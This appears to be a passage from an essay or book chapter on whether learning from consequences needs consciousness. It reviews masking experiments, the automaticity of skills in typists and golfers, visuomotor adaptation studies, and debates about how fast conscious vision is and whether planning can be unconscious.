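To learn from a masked symbol, the brain would have to register it, keep a trace of it for a second or two, choose a response, compare the result with what it expected, and credit that result to a symbol that is no longer there. Skora and colleagues argue that a masked symbol can't support this whole sequence. They suggest that even after people have learned a symbol's value in plain view, signals from the masked symbol may not reach the regions that store that value. On this view, simple associations can form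 unconsciously, but people need consciousness to choose among actions by their consequences.

The theory fits the failures but has trouble explaining the habit test, because a habit is supposed to bypass most of those steps. If the problem were that masked symbols couldn't support long-range integration, habits should have suffered less than goal-directed choices. People showed no sign of either, as one would expect if the symbols had barely registered. Höhmann and colleagues respond that even a habit may require a conscious representation of its context, or that habits may be less distinct from goal-directed action than psychologists usually assume. Either could be right, but accepting either means abandoning the idea that complexity determines what needs consciousness.

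It is also unclear how long unconscious information can last. Reber and colleagues point out that some studies found a limit of a few hundred milliseconds, while others found effects after a minute or even 25 minutes. The spinal rats and the monkeys with blindsight are further counterexamples, because both linked events they may not have been aware of to what followed. The monkeys' spot was neither faint nor masked, which may be why they could learn when people shown masked symbols could not.

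Workspace theories also concern what Block calls access. Even if these theories are right, the masking experiments don't show that the experience of seeing the symbol contributes anything.

A fairer test would compare masked symbols with visible ones that carry equally little information. Experimenters could blur or dim one symbol until people still see it but identify it only 60 per cent of the time, then find a masked symbol that people identify equally often while reporting that they saw nothing. If people learned from the blurred symbol but not the masked one, the amount of information could not explain the difference. If they learned equally little from both, lack of awareness would not explain the earlier players' poor learning.

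## Skilled action: does consciousness recede as performance becomes automatic?

In the ice-cream experiment, masked symbols did not set off the responses that players had learned over 400 trials. Experts have had far more practice. Someone who types 60 words a minute for two hours a day presses about 36,000 keys daily. Experiments on typists and golfers support the claim that practice frees people from attending to the details of their movements, but nobody has shown that they stop being aware of what they are doing. Many psychologists have thought that consciousness largely withdraws from a skilled performance after enough practice. If they are right, people act on consequences without awareness all the time.

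### The classic claim

James called living creatures "bundles of habits" in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Batista (2011), in *William James on Habit*, highlights James's points that habit makes movements simpler, more accurate and less tiring, and that it reduces the conscious attention people need to perform them.

James wrote that habits depend on sensations that people have but don't attend to until something goes wrong. One of his examples is a woman who knits while deep in conversation. If asked how she managed it, she would say that she could feel her hands knitting.

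*Consciousness Reassessed* (Pribram, 2004) quotes a sharper contrast from the physiologist Charles Sherrington: "the more reflex the reflex, the less does mind accompany it". Pribram, who co-wrote the account of Zav., explains the contrast by delay. In a reflexive or habitual response, signals pass through the brain with almost no pause between stimulus and response, whereas awareness requires the brain to hold a pattern of activity for a while before acting on it. He adds that people would spoil their movements if they became aware of them while making them, as when a speaker with a dry mouth notices their tongue and can't go on.

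Pribram thinks people still use consciousness after an action to change what they do next time, once the brain has held on to the results for long enough. His evidence includes experiments in which monkeys had to wait between seeing a stimulus and responding to it. They learned this easily, but not while researchers had temporarily anaesthetised their frontal cortex. This is good evidence that such learning requires the brain to hold information, but it doesn't show that the monkeys have to be conscious of that information, since a brain could hold it unconsciously.

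*Human Performance* (1967), by Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, set out the textbook version of the idea, dividing skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, often by talking themselves through it. In the associative stage, they try out ways of doing it and gradually eliminate their mistakes. In the autonomous stage, the skill needs little attention, and other activities interfere with it less. For example, a learner driver thinks about the clutch before every gear change, but a few years later can change gear while talking.

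### What might recede

This driver might get home unable to remember the last junction. The conversation may have taken all of the driver's attention, or the driver may have attended to the traffic but not to the pedals, so that only the detailed control was automatic. The driver may also have seen the junction clearly and forgotten it within a minute. Most radically, the driver may have stopped at the junction without experiencing it at all.

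Researchers can test the first three possibilities fairly directly. They can give people a second task to see how much attention the skill needs, ask them to concentrate on their movements to see whether this interferes, or ask afterwards what they remember. None of these tests measures what people experience while they act. A person can experience something without concentrating on it, as James's knitter did, and people forget nearly all the steps they take in a day. So if people attend to a skill less or remember less of it, that is only weak evidence that they experience it less.

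### Typists and their mistakes

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) separated what typists believe about their errors from how their fingers respond to them. Skilled typists copied words one at a time while a computer displayed what they typed. The computer sometimes corrected a mistake before it appeared on the screen, and sometimes inserted a mistake into a correctly typed word.

When asked about their errors, typists mostly went by the screen. They took credit for words the computer had corrected and accepted blame for mistakes it had inserted. But they slowed down after pressing a wrong key, even if the computer had hidden the mistake, and did not slow down after a mistake the computer had inserted.

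Logan told Science News (*The fingers don't lie*) that the slowing reflects an automatic assessment of performance. He suggests that a lower system does the typing and a higher one assigns credit and blame. The typists slowed down after errors they denied making. Maier and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their frontal patients, who recognised their errors but did not become more accurate afterwards.

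It is less clear that the typists were unaware of the errors the computer corrected when they made them. A typist might feel a finger slip, see the correct word on the screen and decide that the feeling was wrong. She would then honestly report no error, even though she had briefly been conscious of the slip. In one version of the experiment, Logan and Crump told typists that the computer might change their words and let them say so in their answers. The typists still often took credit for corrected words, so trust in the computer can't be the whole explanation. But they answered after seeing the word, so they may still have felt the slip briefly and then dismissed it.

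The slowing is also a very limited response to an error. It shows that a wrong keystroke affects the next ones, but not that the typist becomes less likely to repeat the mistake.

### What typists know about the keyboard

A fast typist must in some sense know where the keys are, but much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. In a later study by Kristy Snyder, Logan and colleagues, people who typed about 72 words a minute correctly placed an average of only about 15 letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard.

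In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter's key to another's. Some looked at a keyboard, some imagined one, and some typed the two letters before answering. Those who imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than the other two groups. Those who typed the letters first could apparently work out the direction from the movement they had just made, so using their knowledge of the layout helped them become aware of it.

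Attending to this normally unattended level can disrupt performance. In 2009 Logan and Crump asked typists to type only the letters in a word that belonged to one hand. The typists became much slower and made more mistakes. They had no such trouble when colours marked the same letters, so the disruption came from having to think about which hand types which letter, not from leaving letters out.

The typists in these experiments read the word, knew what they wanted to produce and watched it appear. They lacked awareness of how their fingers produced it, but none of the experiments suggests that typists are unaware of typing itself.

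### Golfers who forget their putts

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked experienced golfers and novices to describe how to putt in general and to describe the putt they had just made. The experienced golfers gave longer general descriptions than the novices but shorter descriptions of the putt they had just made. Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia, and argued that experts don't store the steps of a stroke in memory because they don't attend to them.

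They tested this explanation by giving people a putter with an S-shaped shaft and oddly placed weights. The golfers' usual movements did not work with it, and they remembered much more about their putts. This makes it unlikely that golfers say less about individual putts simply because the question bores them.

Later experiments tested the role of attention more directly. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) had experienced golfers putt while either responding to a particular tone in a series or monitoring their swing and saying "stop" the moment it ended. They putted more accurately while listening to the tones. Experienced footballers showed a similar pattern when they dribbled a ball with their better foot, but with their weaker foot they did better when they paid attention to it.

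These results are good evidence that a practised movement needs little attention and that some kinds of attention make it worse. The memory results can't show that the golfers had no experience of the putt. An expert may experience an ordinary putt vividly and then forget it because it was just like the last 50. With the strange putter, every stroke was unusual and so more memorable.

### When the hand learns against instructions

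Golfers have had years of practice, but *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer) reports new learning that went against what people were consciously trying to do.

In this 2006 experiment, people turned their wrist to move a cursor towards one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart in a ring. After they had practised normally, the computer rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise, and they missed twice by about that much. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next target clockwise so that the cursor would hit the intended one.

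Aiming at a different target worked immediately, and errors fell to nearly zero. But as people continued, the cursor missed the correct target by more and more, drifting towards the one they were aiming at. They found this frustrating, and none of them realised that they were getting better at hitting the target they aimed at.

A small calculation shows how learning can make performance worse. Let x be the number of degrees by which the motor system has automatically shifted the hand clockwise of where the person is aiming. At first x is 0, and the cursor lands 45 degrees away from the aiming point, exactly on the true target. Suppose that each movement then removes a tenth of the gap between the cursor and the aiming point:

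x ← x + 0.1(45 − x)

x is 4.5 after the first movement, 8.6 after the second and 12.2 after the third. By then, the gap between the aiming point and the cursor has shrunk from 45 degrees to 32.8, but the cursor misses the true target by 12.2 degrees. The rule corrects the difference between where the person aimed and where the cursor went, regardless of why the person aimed there.

To confirm that people had learned something, Mazzoni and Krakauer asked them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the true target. Without learning, the rotation should have made them miss by 45 degrees again. Mazzoni and Krakauer report an error of 19 degrees, although their estimate that people had learned 42 per cent of the rotation implies an error of about 26. Either figure shows substantial learning. When people were told that the rotation had been switched off, they initially missed by 18.5 degrees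 in the opposite direction. Using the same aiming strategy without any rotation left no such after-effect.

A second group, given no strategy, learned at a similar rate over the first 24 movements. The two groups had only 18 people in total, so this is weak evidence that the strategy made no difference. The second group also eventually learned more.

Participants were surprised by their growing errors at the true target, which they would not have been if they had been deliberately reducing the gap at the aiming point. The objection that people often know more than an interview reveals therefore has less force than usual here. Participants were unaware only of what they were learning, since they could see the cursor and both targets and knew about the rotation.

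This learning also differs from learning through reward. People wanted to hit the true target, but the adaptation made them miss it. The results of their movements changed what they did next, whether or not they liked those results. The adaptation is therefore evidence against Pribram's suggestion that people need awareness to use the results of one act to change the next, but it provides little evidence about whether goal-directed action needs awareness.

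### Separating the strategy from the adaptation

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, extended the training and found that as their errors grew, people noticed they were missing and eventually changed their aim to offset the drift, even while the adaptation continued. Removing the visual markers that people had used as aiming points made the drift much smaller.

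In *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014) measured both kinds of learning throughout the task. They did not tell participants about the 45-degree rotation, which lasted for 320 movements. Half of the 60 participants saw a ring of numbers around the target and, before each reach, called out the number they were aiming for. If someone aimed 15 degrees clockwise of the target and their hand went 40 degrees clockwise, the researchers attributed 15 degrees to explicit learning and the other 25 to implicit learning.

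Explicit learning, measured by people's stated aims, changed a lot at first as they tried different directions, and then settled down. Implicit learning grew slowly and steadily. Seeing the cursor throughout the movement, instead of only at the end, increased implicit learning and reduced explicit learning.

Asking people where they were aiming also affected their movements. Over the first eight movements with the rotation, those who reported their aim changed direction by about 11 or 12 degrees on average, compared with 5 to 7 for those who did not. Being asked may have led them to consider aiming away from the target. By the end of training, the groups did not differ significantly.

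The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of learning add up to the total, but direct measurements of each don't always sum to it. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that both respond to errors in the task, so a successful strategy leaves less error for implicit learning to correct. That would make the two less independent than Mazzoni and Krakauer thought. On either account, people can report the strategy behind part of their improvement but not the implicit change behind the rest.

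### The case for the thinking expert

In *Thought in Action* (2016), the philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about what they are doing and that this need not harm their performance. She objects that the golf experiments used artificial tasks with little at stake. Golfers don't normally wait for the end of a swing to say "stop", and if doing so made them putt badly, it may be because it distracted them from what they usually think about. Many of the participants were also good amateurs, whereas top performers may have learned to monitor themselves without harming their performance.

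Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) offer a more detailed alternative, in which conscious control moves to a higher level as a skill develops. A learner has to think about how to brake, while an experienced driver can leave that to habit and think about what the lorry ahead will do. The expert's conscious control and automatic movements work together, and conscious control increases when conditions become difficult.

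This account explains the golf results fairly well. An expert making a short putt on an indoor mat has almost nothing to decide, so listening to tones shouldn't do much harm. On a sloping green in the wind, the same distraction might do much more. The strange putter made even a short putt difficult, and the golfers seem to have started paying attention again, as the account predicts. The typing experiments also fit, because typists attended to the words and typed the individual letters automatically.

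Montero's objection to the artificial tasks is also fair, but it doesn't account for all the evidence. Both of Beilock's extra tasks were artificial, and the one that involved the swing harmed performance more. When Logan and Crump had typists select letters by colour instead of by which hand typed them, the difficulty disappeared. Some kinds of attention to detail seem to disrupt a well-practised skill, at least in people who are skilled but not world-class.

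Much of the evidence that experts stay aware comes from their own reports. A dancer who describes her thoughts after a performance may be reconstructing them, just as a typist may infer from the screen that she made a mistake. Athletes who say they thought of nothing could be wrong for the same reason. Even if a dancer does think about the next phrase while she dances, that thought may not make her dance better. To test whether such thoughts help, researchers would have to disrupt experts' strategic thinking without otherwise occupying their attention, and see whether their choices got worse.

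### Is conscious vision too slow?

Fast sports seem to provide a simpler argument for automatic control. A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel argue that conscious vision usually takes at least 350 milliseconds to develop. If it does, the batter would consciously see the ball leave the pitcher's hand at most 25 milliseconds before it arrived, too late to guide the swing.

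Fleming and Michel base this estimate mainly on cases in which a later event changes how an earlier one looks. In one experiment, people saw a pair of slightly misaligned lines at the start of a moving display. If lines misaligned in the opposite direction appeared up to 450 milliseconds later, people could no longer say which way the first pair had been misaligned. Fleming and Michel infer that the experience of the first pair was not yet settled when the later lines appeared. People could instead have seen the first misalignment and immediately lost the information, but Fleming and Michel argue that this objection would also undermine ordinary masking experiments, in which researchers generally accept that people did not see the masked picture.

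In *Too slow to see?*, Arstila and Railo object that these effects are rare and that conscious perception can emerge after about 200 milliseconds. That would give the batter 175 milliseconds in which consciously seeing the throw could still affect the swing. Mann and Wu, in *Integrating seeing-for-movement and seeing-for-thought in elite action*, also doubt that vision divides neatly into a conscious kind and an unconscious kind that guides movement. They distinguish seeing for movement from seeing for thought, and say that elite athletes appear to coordinate the two.

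The timing matters less if the batter has made some decisions before the throw. A batter can consciously expect a slow ball because of what the pitcher did earlier in the game, and prepare for it. The final adjustments might then be unconscious, but the batter would still be acting on a conscious judgment about earlier outcomes. Similarly, people in the tracing task chose their goal consciously and corrected their hand movements without noticing.

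### Can planning be unconscious?

Adjusting a swing is different from working out which action will produce a desired result. Fleming and Michel think conscious vision evolved to help with this second task, which they call model-based planning. Such planning lets a rat stop pressing a lever for food that has been devalued. In their view, an animal that can see a predator from far away has time to compare escape routes, and conscious vision gives it a stable picture of its surroundings to plan with.

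Fleming and Michel don't think planning has to be conscious. When a rat approaches a fork in a maze, cells in its hippocampus can alternate between patterns that represent the two paths ahead, spending about an eighth of a second on each. They think people also run through possible futures like this, too quickly to experience them. So a person would be conscious of the scene but not of most of the comparisons based on it.

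Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reply that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. They argue that Fleming and Michel must therefore accept either that conscious perception serves conscious planning or that it serves some other purpose. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn favour the second answer. Krakauer's experiment with Mazzoni is one of the best demonstrations of unconscious motor learning, so his position shows that someone can accept that the body adapts unconsciously and still deny that people plan unconsciously.

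The hippocampal recordings don't settle the dispute. They show that a rat's brain represents places the rat might go, but not that the rat compares their value and chooses on that basis. They also don't show that the rat is unaware of what the cells represent. The activity is so fast that people probably wouldn't experience each possibility separately, but they might still experience the whole process as a moment's hesitation.

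Other experiments suggest that flexible choices depend on awareness of the relevant information. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey asked the blindsight patient G.Y. to say "down" when a pattern appeared in the upper part of his visual field and "up" when it appeared in the lower part. He did this easily where he could see. In his blind field he tended to name the pattern's actual position, especially when the pattern had higher contrast. If he had failed only because the signal was weak, strengthening it should have helped. The result is impressive, but it comes from one patient, and reversing a response is a simpler task than planning a route.

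In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig make a different objection, that a system could carry out all the functions Fleming and Michel assign to consciousness, including model-based computation, without being conscious. This is compatible with Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn's claim if that claim is only about people and other animals.

### Skills that people learned with awareness

An experienced typist no longer thinks about where the letters are, but may have needed to while learning. If the stages described by Fitts and Posner are right, people begin by thinking about the details they later ignore. Automatic performance therefore doesn't show that awareness was unnecessary for learning. To show that, researchers have to remove awareness while people are learning.

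Being aware of something while learning also doesn't show that the learning required awareness. Mazzoni and Krakauer cite studies in which people adapted to a rotation without being aware of it, including some in which the rotation increased in small steps. They also cite evidence that people who can't form new conscious memories learn to trace a shape in a mirror as quickly as healthy people do. So people can learn some motor skills without being aware of the distortion they are correcting, or without remembering their earlier practice.

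Richard Masters (1992) had novices practise golf putting, some with coaching instructions and others while calling out random letters, which made it hard to think about technique. Those who called out letters improved, although they could later state few rules about how to putt, so people don't need to know many explicit rules to get better at putting. They also lagged behind the other learners, which could mean that conscious rules help, or that calling out letters distracted them in some other way.

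But Masters's novices knew that they were trying to hole the ball, and they saw where each putt went. The people who adapted to a gradual rotation also saw the cursor and wanted it to reach the target. People in these studies were unaware of their method but aware of their goal and the result, so the studies can't show whether someone could learn to putt without being aware of where the ball had gone.
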